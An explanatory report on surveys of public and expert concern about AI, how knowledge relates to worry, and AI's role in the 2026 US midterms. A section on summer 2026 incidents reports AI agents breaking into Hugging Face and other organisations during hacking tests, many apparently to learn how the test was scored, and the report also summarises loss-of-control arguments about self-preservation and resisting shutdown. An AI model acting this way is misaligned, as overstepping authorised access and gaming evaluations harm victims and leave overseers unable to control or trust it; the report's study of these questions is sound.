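*Study Report*, which Travis M. wrote for Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools on reasoning, describes an October 2025 survey of 403 American adults. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible harms from AI on a scale from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The harms included job losses, scams, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially everything. Each person's average rating served as a measure of their overall concern. The median was 2.63, between "somewhat" and "moderately" concerned.

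People who said they knew a lot about AI were about as concerned as people who said they knew little. The correlation was −0.06, which could easily be due to chance. Travis M. also checked whether concern rises as people begin to learn about AI and falls later, but found no such curve. But hardly anything else predicted concern either. Twelve traits, including age, education, income and politics, together explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people.

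The sample also provides little evidence about people at either extreme of self-rated knowledge. Only one participant claimed to have no knowledge of AI, which is not surprising, since Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 95% of American adults have heard at least a little about it. Ten participants called themselves experts, four of them "world class". That is more world-class experts than one would expect among 403 people recruited online, which is a reason to be careful with self-ratings.

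Surveys about particular uses of AI give a similar result. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) analysed answers from 3,915 members of a representative Dutch panel. On average, respondents leaned towards agreeing that more automated decisions in healthcare would be risky, and their AI literacy made no reliable difference to this. Literacy was another kind of self-rated knowledge, since people rated themselves on statements such as being able to recognise when a website uses AI to tailor its content. People who felt more familiar with technologies such as chatbots and deepfakes saw slightly more risk in automated healthcare decisions (a standardised effect of 0.07), but they also expected them to be more helpful (0.18). Familiarity with AI may make people think of more reasons both for and against using it.

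Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, had 488 Germans read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both take legal advice from AI. The two fail to agree, and another AI system settles the dispute in court without a human judge. Neither self-rated knowledge of AI nor use of it predicted whether readers thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but readers who believed AI gives fair and trustworthy recommendations were more likely to think they did. This is weaker evidence about worry than the Dutch survey, because someone can think the risks are serious and the benefits even greater.

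Other researchers have found a relationship between knowledge and perceived risk. According to Kieslich and colleagues, a 2023 study by Said and others found that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks. But nobody knows the true level of most of these risks, so it is safer to conclude only that these people saw less risk.

The most useful evidence comes from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), in which 1,000 people online answered 17 multiple-choice questions about AI and rated how much they feared that it would turn against humans, make them obsolete, cost them their humanity or stop them connecting with each other. For each extra right answer, fear was 0.09 points lower on a seven-point scale. Someone who got 15 questions right would therefore score about 0.4 points lower than someone who got 10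 or 11 right. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.11, roughly as weak as the relationships that Allum and colleagues found between scores on science quizzes and approval of technology.

If understanding had to come first, people who know more about AI should fear it more, which is the opposite of this result. But the result doesn't show that learning about AI calms people. In another of the studies by Tully and colleagues, scores on the AI test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature, so the people who feared AI less may simply have been better informed in general. The measure of fear also combined four fears, only one of which resembles loss of control. The test covered general knowledge of AI rather than how a system might come to deceive its operators.

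People who scored lower on AI knowledge were also keener on AI products, even though they feared AI more and thought it less capable. Tully and colleagues attribute this to awe. A program that can write a poem seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that makes it appealing. People can feel both awe and fear, so enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to whether someone fears it.

How often people use AI is also a poor guide to what they know about it. Among another 401 people, those who scored lower on the test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. When the researchers asked four groups of people to predict the relationship, between 64% and 74% of each group expected people who knew more to want to use AI more.

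In the Dutch survey, people who more often asked chatbots about their health tended to see less risk in automated healthcare (−0.11). This relationship was stronger than those for familiarity or self-rated literacy. Good experiences may have reassured them, but people who distrust AI presumably don't ask it about their health in the first place.

The answer depends on what researchers count as knowing about AI. Self-rated knowledge has little or no relationship with concern, while people who do better on a test, or who use chatbots more, seem slightly less worried. Self-ratings may hide differences between people who feel informed for different reasons. One person may feel well informed because she uses AI at work, and another because he has read books arguing that it will end the world. If she worries less than average and he worries more, the two cancel out in a correlation.

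### AI experts and the public

People who build or study AI know more about how it works than an online quiz can measure. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI experts' opinions with the public's, using Pew Research Center surveys from 2024. The surveys covered 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults, according to eWeek.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
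|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Highly worried about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Highly worried about losing human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly worried about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Highly worried about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

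Experts were much less concerned than the public overall, but they worried at least as much about bias and inaccurate information, which specialists can observe and measure in existing systems. The gap was widest over jobs. Knowing how a language model works is not much help in predicting whether AI will put accountants out of work, because that also depends on what employers do, how fast prices fall and what new jobs appear.

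The experts' own prospects could explain part of the difference. About three-quarters of them thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, compared with a quarter of the public. People whose careers depend on AI have reasons to feel good about it that are unrelated to understanding it, and people who find AI alarming may avoid working on it. Where experts work also seems to matter. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A difference in how well the two groups understand AI seems unlikely to explain that gap.

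Pew Research Center (2025) also reports that 56% of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. A person can be excited about a technology and still want rules for it, so we can't assume that people who become less concerned will stop supporting regulation.

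*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison, using surveys from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, of 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. The students were more supportive than the public of using AI, though not of regulating it. The comparison can't show that the course reassured them, because nearly all the students had also worked in computing or another technical field and might have given the same answers before taking it. The researchers found that people's values mattered too, including the attitudes to individual freedom and equality that Kahan and colleagues had linked to opinions about climate change.

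None of the worries in the table is about loss of control. In 2023, other researchers asked AI specialists to estimate the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the average to 16%. The specialists all knew a lot about AI, so general knowledge of the technology can't explain their disagreement.

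### Knowing the arguments

The fourth step in the account of loss of control, that almost any aim gives a system a reason to keep running and gain resources, has a technical name, *instrumental convergence*. To find out whether experts knew such ideas, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

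Almost all the experts were familiar with the basic methods of machine learning, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Just 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which understates the familiarity his results show. The figures were similar for *scalable oversight*, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The broader "alignment problem", of getting AI to pursue human values and interests, was better known, though a third had at most heard the name.

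People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Knowing how AI works therefore seems to be different from knowing the arguments about its dangers, and the two may go with opposite attitudes.

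Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. This applies the deficit model to AI researchers instead of the public, and it has the same difficulty with cause and effect, since people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it and learn the terms. About one in ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through an AI safety fellowship programme. They knew the terms and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, giving it an average of 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. This small group alone could produce much of the correlation.

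People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, although most of them barely knew the phrase. Some must have worked out the idea themselves or met it under another name, so a survey that tests vocabulary will understate what they know.

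Other experts had understood an argument and rejected it. One objected to a passage that predicted rapid advances from past trends, because the same reasoning about computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than the shortest meaningful length in physics. This expert may be wrong about AI, but explaining the trend again is unlikely to change their mind.

The survey received only 111 replies to about 1,090 invitations, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general. People with strong opinions about AI safety in either direction may have been more likely to reply. The survey is better evidence that many capable researchers haven't studied the case for loss of control than of what they would think if they had.

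### When people read or hear the case

Field also ran a small experiment in which he assigned the experts at random to one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman systems. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the magazine article did. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect, such as experts changing their minds after five minutes of reading.

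Lay people might be easier to persuade. In Travis M.'s study, 200 participants read a one-sentence definition of each of the 16 harms, while 203 others also read a longer description with examples. The definition of superintelligence described AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. The longer description explained why such an AI might be impossible to control. In its example, a system told to make as much money as possible would try to take over every resource on the planet and prevent anyone from stopping it, because it would make less money if it stopped. The first group therefore got little more than hazard knowledge, while the second also learned part of the mechanism.

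The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference, but the experiment was too small to establish that. A quarter of the participants averaged 2 or less and the median was 2.63, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.18 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 0.3. An increase of 0.14 is 3.5% of the scale, similar to the rise of about 4% in acceptance of global warming when Ranney and Clark's Berkeley students read about the greenhouse effect. An effect of that size is worth having if the explanation takes almost no effort, though it would not make an unconcerned public frightened.

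The average also covers 16 very different texts. The passage on jobs was about the spinning jenny, and the one on bias described how courts use risk scores. Most of the texts illustrated a danger that people could already picture from the definition. If explaining the mechanism matters for any harm, it should matter for superintelligence, where the steps are least obvious. An average over all 16 harms would largely hide a change in one.

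People at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 heard much more of the argument. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience questioned him for another 13. One of Kestin's objections was that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

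People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%, and the change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Heard or read beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
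|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, as one would expect if the arguments were new only to them. The fall among the experts means little, since it comes from two people. The ranges exaggerate some changes, because a person who moved from 39% to 41% would count as moving 20 points.

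The bigger problem is that the survey had no comparison group. The audience had just spent an hour with a speaker who thinks AI will probably kill everyone and who was one of the two people running the survey. Some attendees may have raised their estimates to be agreeable, even though the survey was anonymous. The attendees had also chosen to come to a talk about human extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was already in the 40% to 60% range, far above the AI specialists' 5%. The two groups answered slightly different questions more than two years apart, but those differences can hardly explain most of the gap.

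Nobody tested what the audience had learned, either. Their confidence in their own estimates rose, most among those who had heard only a little before. That could mean they now understood how loss of control might happen, or that they found Soares convincing. People who read a metaphor about the greenhouse effect also felt they understood more, but did no better on a test. To show that understanding made the difference, Kestin and Soares would have needed a second audience that heard Soares's conclusion without his reasons.

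Before the talk, people at the event who had heard a lot about the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who had heard a little, which also fits badly with Field's survey. If learning the arguments generally made people more worried, those who had heard a lot should have given higher estimates. Newcomers may have come only if they were already anxious, while the well-read came out of interest whatever their views. But people can also know the arguments well and think them weak.

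### Awareness, estimates and support for action

These experiments measure different things, some of which are much easier to change than others. Awareness is probably the easiest. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to draw public attention to the danger, has tested news articles and videos by questioning people before and after they saw them. It asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts them as aware if they list AI, robots or computers. In a survey of about 300 Americans that it reported later, 24% counted as aware.

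Asking people to name the dangers themselves is better than asking whether they have heard of AI extinction, because a leading question encourages people to say yes. But it works less well right after they watch a video on the subject, because anyone who paid attention will remember to list AI, whether or not they understood or believed the explanation. A gain in awareness is mostly a gain in hazard knowledge, which people can get from a headline.

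Estimates of probability are harder to interpret, because how much people worry about a risk does not always match how likely they think it is. This happens with brain tumours, and it may happen more easily when the danger is fifty years off and nobody has seen an example. In a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 22% of Americans thought AI-caused extinction moderately likely within 50 years. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasons that at least 22% should therefore worry about AI a lot, but some of those respondents may not. The Existential Risk Observatory sensibly asks about concern separately, on a scale from 0 to 10.

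Evidence on support for policy is more limited. At the Harvard event, the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement started too high to rise much, and people can call something a priority without supporting any particular law. When Hou and colleagues gave people articles warning of catastrophe, the readers lost some faith in safety testing, which might lead them to want stricter tests or to conclude that tests are useless.

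Campaigners who want people to act may do better by talking about dangers of AI other than existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports how 1,063 respondents reacted to different messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Any of these could explain the result, but the ranking doesn't show which does. In the ratings that Travis M. collected, job losses also ranked above superintelligence, at fourth and thirteenth of the 16 harms, although people were on average at least somewhat concerned about both.

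Explaining the mechanism better would remove only some of these obstacles. It could help people see how quickly AI might improve, just as a worked example of doubling helped people forecast Covid-19 cases. It would do less for people who follow every step but still can't feel that the danger affects them. Parents who worry about a child confiding in a chatbot, or about losing their own job to one, don't need that explanation because they already know what they could lose.

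## From worry to priority and action

A parent who fears losing their job to a chatbot may well do nothing about it. They may see nothing they can do, or they may need to worry about this month's rent first. Neither reason has much to do with how well they understand chatbots.

### Judging the remedy as well as the danger

*Protection motivation theory*, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, says that people make two judgements before they protect themselves. They judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. They also judge the remedy, meaning whether it works, whether they could carry it out, and what it would cost them in money, effort or pleasure. Rogers at first multiplied three of these together:

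protection motivation = severity × likelihood × effectiveness of the remedy

If this is right, someone who thinks a remedy is useless has no motive to use it, however grave and likely the harm. In 1983 Rogers dropped the strict multiplication and added people's confidence in their ability to act. He kept the idea that people act on a threat mainly when they think they can do something about it. People who feel frightened and helpless may try to reduce their fear instead of the danger, for instance by changing the channel or deciding that the experts exaggerate.

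Sheeran, Harris and Epton tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of experiments that had made people see or feel a risk as greater, mostly to their health. Across 217 comparisons, intentions to act rose by 0.31 standard deviations. Behaviour, measured in 93 comparisons, changed by 0.23, so the average person in a warned group did more to protect themselves than about 59% of people in an unwarned one. The effects were much larger (0.98 for intentions and 0.45 for behaviour) when an experiment also persuaded people that the remedy worked and that they could manage it. Those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the pattern matches what Rogers's theory predicts.

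Raising concern changes what people do, but not by much unless they also have a remedy they believe in. This is a problem for anyone trying to rouse the public about loss of control of AI, because one citizen's vote has almost no effect on whether a company trains a dangerous system. Most of the experiments, however, were about things one person can do alone, such as using sunscreen. People still vote and protest, partly because they think about what a group could achieve, so for AI the belief that matters is probably that a government or a movement could succeed.

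Many Americans seem to doubt that they can do anything about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story about an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago. He can picture self-driving trucks on his motorway day and night, and he mentions *The Terminator*, but he says of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In the same poll, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) had found in July that 51% agreed with neither party's policies on it. People who want the government to act on AI but see no party worth voting for have little sense of efficacy, however concerned they are.

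### Whether worries compete

Some psychologists think people have a *finite pool of worry*, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about others. Elke Weber popularized the idea in research on climate change. Her main example was a study of Argentine farmers, who worried less about politics as they worried more about the weather, although the political risks had not changed.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harder test of the idea that people have a small, finite pool of worry. If they did, a frightening new disease should have reduced their worry about climate change. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people in 2019 and June 2020 and found that their concern about climate change had not fallen. Sisco, Weber and colleagues later found that people who worried more about Covid also tended to worry more about climate change. People did give climate change less attention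 while the pandemic dominated the news, which suggests that attention is more limited than worry.

Critics of AI safety campaigns similarly say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about catastrophic risk. The headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. However, the experiments measured concern straight after reading, and newspaper editors and parliaments with limited time do have to choose between subjects.

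Worry about AI can probably grow without reducing worry about rent or war. But these issues still compete for attention, and surveys of salience are meant to measure that competition.

### How pollsters measure priority

The traditional question asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. Most people can give only one answer, or the first few that come to mind, so an issue that everybody ranks third may hardly appear. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2005 that the question also mixes up how important an issue is with how badly things are going. People who care a lot about the economy may stop naming it when the economy does well. They may also name what matters to the country when the researcher wants to know what will decide their own vote.

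The question can also undercount concern about AI, because it misses people who name a related problem instead. A person who expects a machine to take their job may answer "the economy", and one whose electricity bill has gone up because of a new data centre may answer "the cost of living".

Other poll questions have different faults, and their results make AI look like anything from a minor issue to a decisive one. In October 2026, voters rated 16 issues one at a time for Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* reports another AP-NORC poll from that month, about priorities for the next Congress. After the congressional elections on 3 November, Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported results from the NBC News exit poll, and CBS News (2026) published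 its own.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is this issue very important to your vote? (Pew) | Registered voters | AI 44%, 11th of 16 issues; the economy 84% |
| Should this be one of Congress's highest priorities? (AP-NORC) | Registered voters | New AI laws about 40%; lowering the cost of living about 80% |
| Was this a crucial or major factor in your vote? (NBC News) | Midterm voters | 56% |
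| Which one issue matters most? (CBS News) | Midterm voters | The economy first, the state of democracy second |

The 56% is less impressive than it sounds, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and roughly nine in ten said it of government corruption and of the cost of living. It is also unclear how much of the 56% reflects concern about AI itself, since a voter who cared only about noise from a data centre's cooling system could have said yes. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as being about data centres, while Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes it as being about AI and data centres together.

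The AP-NORC polls show how large the gap between concern and priority can be. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half that share of registered voters wanted AI laws to be among Congress's highest priorities. The two groups and questions differ, but a person can easily think human control is important without making AI laws a top priority. It is much easier to agree that AI should stay under human control than to say that Congress should deal with it before other issues.

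### Opinion from 2023 to 2026

The same gap existed three years earlier. In a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 72% of American adults said they worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives, yet 51% supported a pause on AI research. Many people must have supported the pause without worrying much about AI day to day.

General opinion of AI has since become more hostile. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports on a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in mid-March 2026. In the poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 percentage points since April 2025, and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points. These are some of the best figures on change because the same pollster asked about the same things a year apart.

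Belief in the worst outcome seems to have changed much less. In October 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, roughly the same as in August 2025. When Reuters and Ipsos asked in May 2023 whether AI could threaten civilisation, 61% said it could. The questions were worded differently, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but the results don't suggest a large rise.

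Other polls give figures that seem to conflict. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports a poll for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction because of AI. *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (Talking Points Memo) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

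Most of the difference comes from the threshold used in each question. In the Politico poll, 20% called the risk significant and 17% thought extinction almost certain. The total, 37%, is close to the 33% who called the risk high. About six in ten Americans think AI could cause a catastrophe, and about a third think the danger is large. We can't tell from these labels what probability people had in mind.

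People who fear AI don't necessarily want to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. But very few wanted to stop AI development completely. Respondents wanted it to slow down, though most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. It is hard to see how a government could do both without an agreement with China, but people answering a survey don't have to reconcile their answers.

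Democrats and Republicans may be starting to divide over AI. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in the ABC poll 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. But Talking Points Memo saw little difference between the parties in the Politico poll, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow party or age. Any gap between the parties is still much narrower than the one over climate change.

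### What the summer's break-ins changed

People sometimes react far more strongly to an event than the damage seems to justify. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the accident killed nobody, yet it led to costly new rules and helped to turn Americans against nuclear power. In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed an explanation, the *social amplification of risk*. People take an accident as a signal of what else might happen. Journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours pass the signal on, and each may strengthen or weaken it. People and institutions then respond to the signal, so the effects can spread to companies and technologies that had no part in the accident.

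Slovic argued that the signal is strongest when people dread a hazard and think nobody understands it well. A train crash can kill many people without teaching the public anything new about trains, whereas a small leak from a genetic engineering laboratory might suggest the scientists have lost control. On this theory, even a harmless accident with an AI system that nobody fully understands should be a very strong signal.

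Several AI security incidents occurred in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites.

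Companies and politicians reacted strongly. OpenAI paused some of its training, and heads of AI companies called for slower development. In late September, several of them went to the White House and signed a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. Kasperson's theory predicts these wider effects.

The public's beliefs seem to have moved much less. The Reuters/Ipsos figure on loss of control was about the same in October as fourteen months earlier. In February, before the break-ins, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in October 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. Quinnipiac measured a rise in hostility, but that rise had happened by March.

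The break-ins may still have had an effect. Two polls of 1,000 people each cannot reliably detect a change of less than about four points, and concern could have jumped in August and fallen back by October. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, a larger share than for any other danger reported, including job losses. Hacking is also much closer to the break-ins than extinction is. The summer's news may well have put it at the top, but a single poll cannot show what people thought in June.

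Perhaps most people learned nothing new from the break-ins. Someone who already thought that AI could get out of control would take the news as confirmation and give the pollster the same answer as before. The break-ins also harmed companies rather than people's savings or health, so those who had not been worried had little reason to start. The engineers and company heads had more to learn, because they had expected their tests to contain the agents.

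AI probably did become a higher priority for voters during 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November, and only 6% included AI or data centres. By November, candidates were building campaigns around them. But the staff were predicting what voters would think, and no poll asked voters the same question before and after the break-ins. The campaigns were also mainly about data centres, which had drawn fierce opposition before any agent reached Hugging Face.

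### AI in the midterm elections

Data centres are large buildings full of computers that companies use to run older internet services and to train and run AI systems. In June 2026 Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, became the first in the country to ban them by public vote. According to the Los Angeles Times' *voters in Monterey Park ban data centers* (2026), a developer had proposed building one less than 500 feet from the nearest home. It would have used three times as much electricity as the whole city. The developer withdrew after residents protested, the council banned data centres, and 86% of the votes then counted were for making the ban permanent.

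On 3 November, 41 local measures on data centres were on ballots in ten states, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and voters chose new limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings on very large industrial projects. Other counts of the measures range from just under 40 to 45. More than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and 77% of voters overall sided against the industry, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

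Many of the successful measures were narrower than Mother Jones reports when it writes that they either banned data centres or halted every planned facility. Some applied only to sites that would draw more than 25 megawatts, and others lasted only 180 days. Others were outright bans, including those in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, which passed with 76% and 77% of the vote. Campaigners also had reason to put measures on the ballot where they expected to win. Forty wins out of 41 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in an average American town, although 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose a data centre in their own community.

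The races for office are harder to interpret. Democrats who campaigned partly on a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent the face of data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes similar campaigns in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

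But Democrats did well nearly everywhere. Trump's approval was 38% in the CBS exit poll. In Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), most of the roughly 80,000 voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue. So candidates who attacked data centres might also have won if they had attacked something else.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%. Opponents were still more likely to intend to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and background. This is weak evidence that data centres won votes, because people who have already chosen a candidate often adopt that candidate's opinions. The ballot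 measures are better evidence of what people wanted, because they asked voters to decide directly on data centres.

Groups that care about AI regulation also spent heavily. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose backers in the technology industry want lighter rules, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, many of whom were running in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado.

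Their most expensive contest had the opposite result. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Miller and colleagues describe him as buried by Big Tech's money, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him.

Losing control of AI did come up in the elections. Jon Ossoff, who kept his Senate seat in Georgia, complained on election night that technology magnates were building bunkers while warning that their own products could cause extinction. But no town voted on how companies should test or contain their systems, and no exit poll shows how many people voted with loss of control in mind.

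### Why data centres and not loss of control

An obvious explanation is that people can picture a data centre. They know what a large, noisy building is and what a higher electricity bill would mean, whereas the account of how humans could lose control of AI has five disputed steps. Nazzaro and Frazin call data centres one of the only tangible forms that AI takes. If this were the whole explanation, people would act on any harm they could easily imagine.

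Job losses show that a risk can be easy to picture without prompting much action. Almost anyone can imagine losing a job, and most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that the government should protect workers, as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Yet the November ballots had no wave of measures on jobs like the one on data centres. So far, action on jobs looks more like action on loss of control than action on data centres, although job losses are much easier to picture than loss of control.

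People may not feel that the threat to jobs extends to their own. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reports a November 2025 poll in which 58% of voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created within five years. But only 12% of employed voters were extremely concerned about their own job, and 29% were not at all concerned. In Saad's (2026) *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. That was seven points more than a year earlier, but far below the 70% who expected fewer jobs in general.

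Closeness also helps to explain the votes on data centres, but only partly. Opposition in the ABC poll was higher when the question was about people's own communities, but about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and few of them can have been thinking only of their own neighbourhood. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 71% opposed a data centre in their local area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power station there. Closeness can't explain this difference, because both would be equally close.

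General dislike of AI may well be one reason people oppose data centres. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. The affect heuristic would predict this, because people who feel bad about AI would also tend to feel bad about the buildings that house it. Opponents seldom give dislike of AI as their reason. Half of those who gave Gallup a reason mentioned resources such as water and energy. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% a distrust of AI or its makers. But people don't always know why they dislike something, and concern about water is a more respectable reason to give than a bad feeling.

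Similar protests took place before most people had any feelings about AI. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a local party that opposed a huge Meta data centre won the council elections in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and Meta gave up the plan that summer. Residents of Cerrillos, in Santiago, had been campaigning since 2019 against a Google data centre that would have used scarce water. Neither campaign can have depended on fear of chatbots, so towns can oppose data centres without disliking AI, though that dislike may have widened opposition in America.

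People also find it easier to act on a risk when they have to give up little, as with the ozone layer, where manufacturers could replace the gas in spray cans. A town that refuses a data centre gives up jobs and taxes that it never had. An industry group complained about this loss in Monterey Park, and CBS polling earlier in the year found that more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to harm it. People evidently thought the loss was worth accepting. Slowing AI across the country could seem a much greater sacrifice, since many people think it would mean falling behind China or waiting longer for new medicines.

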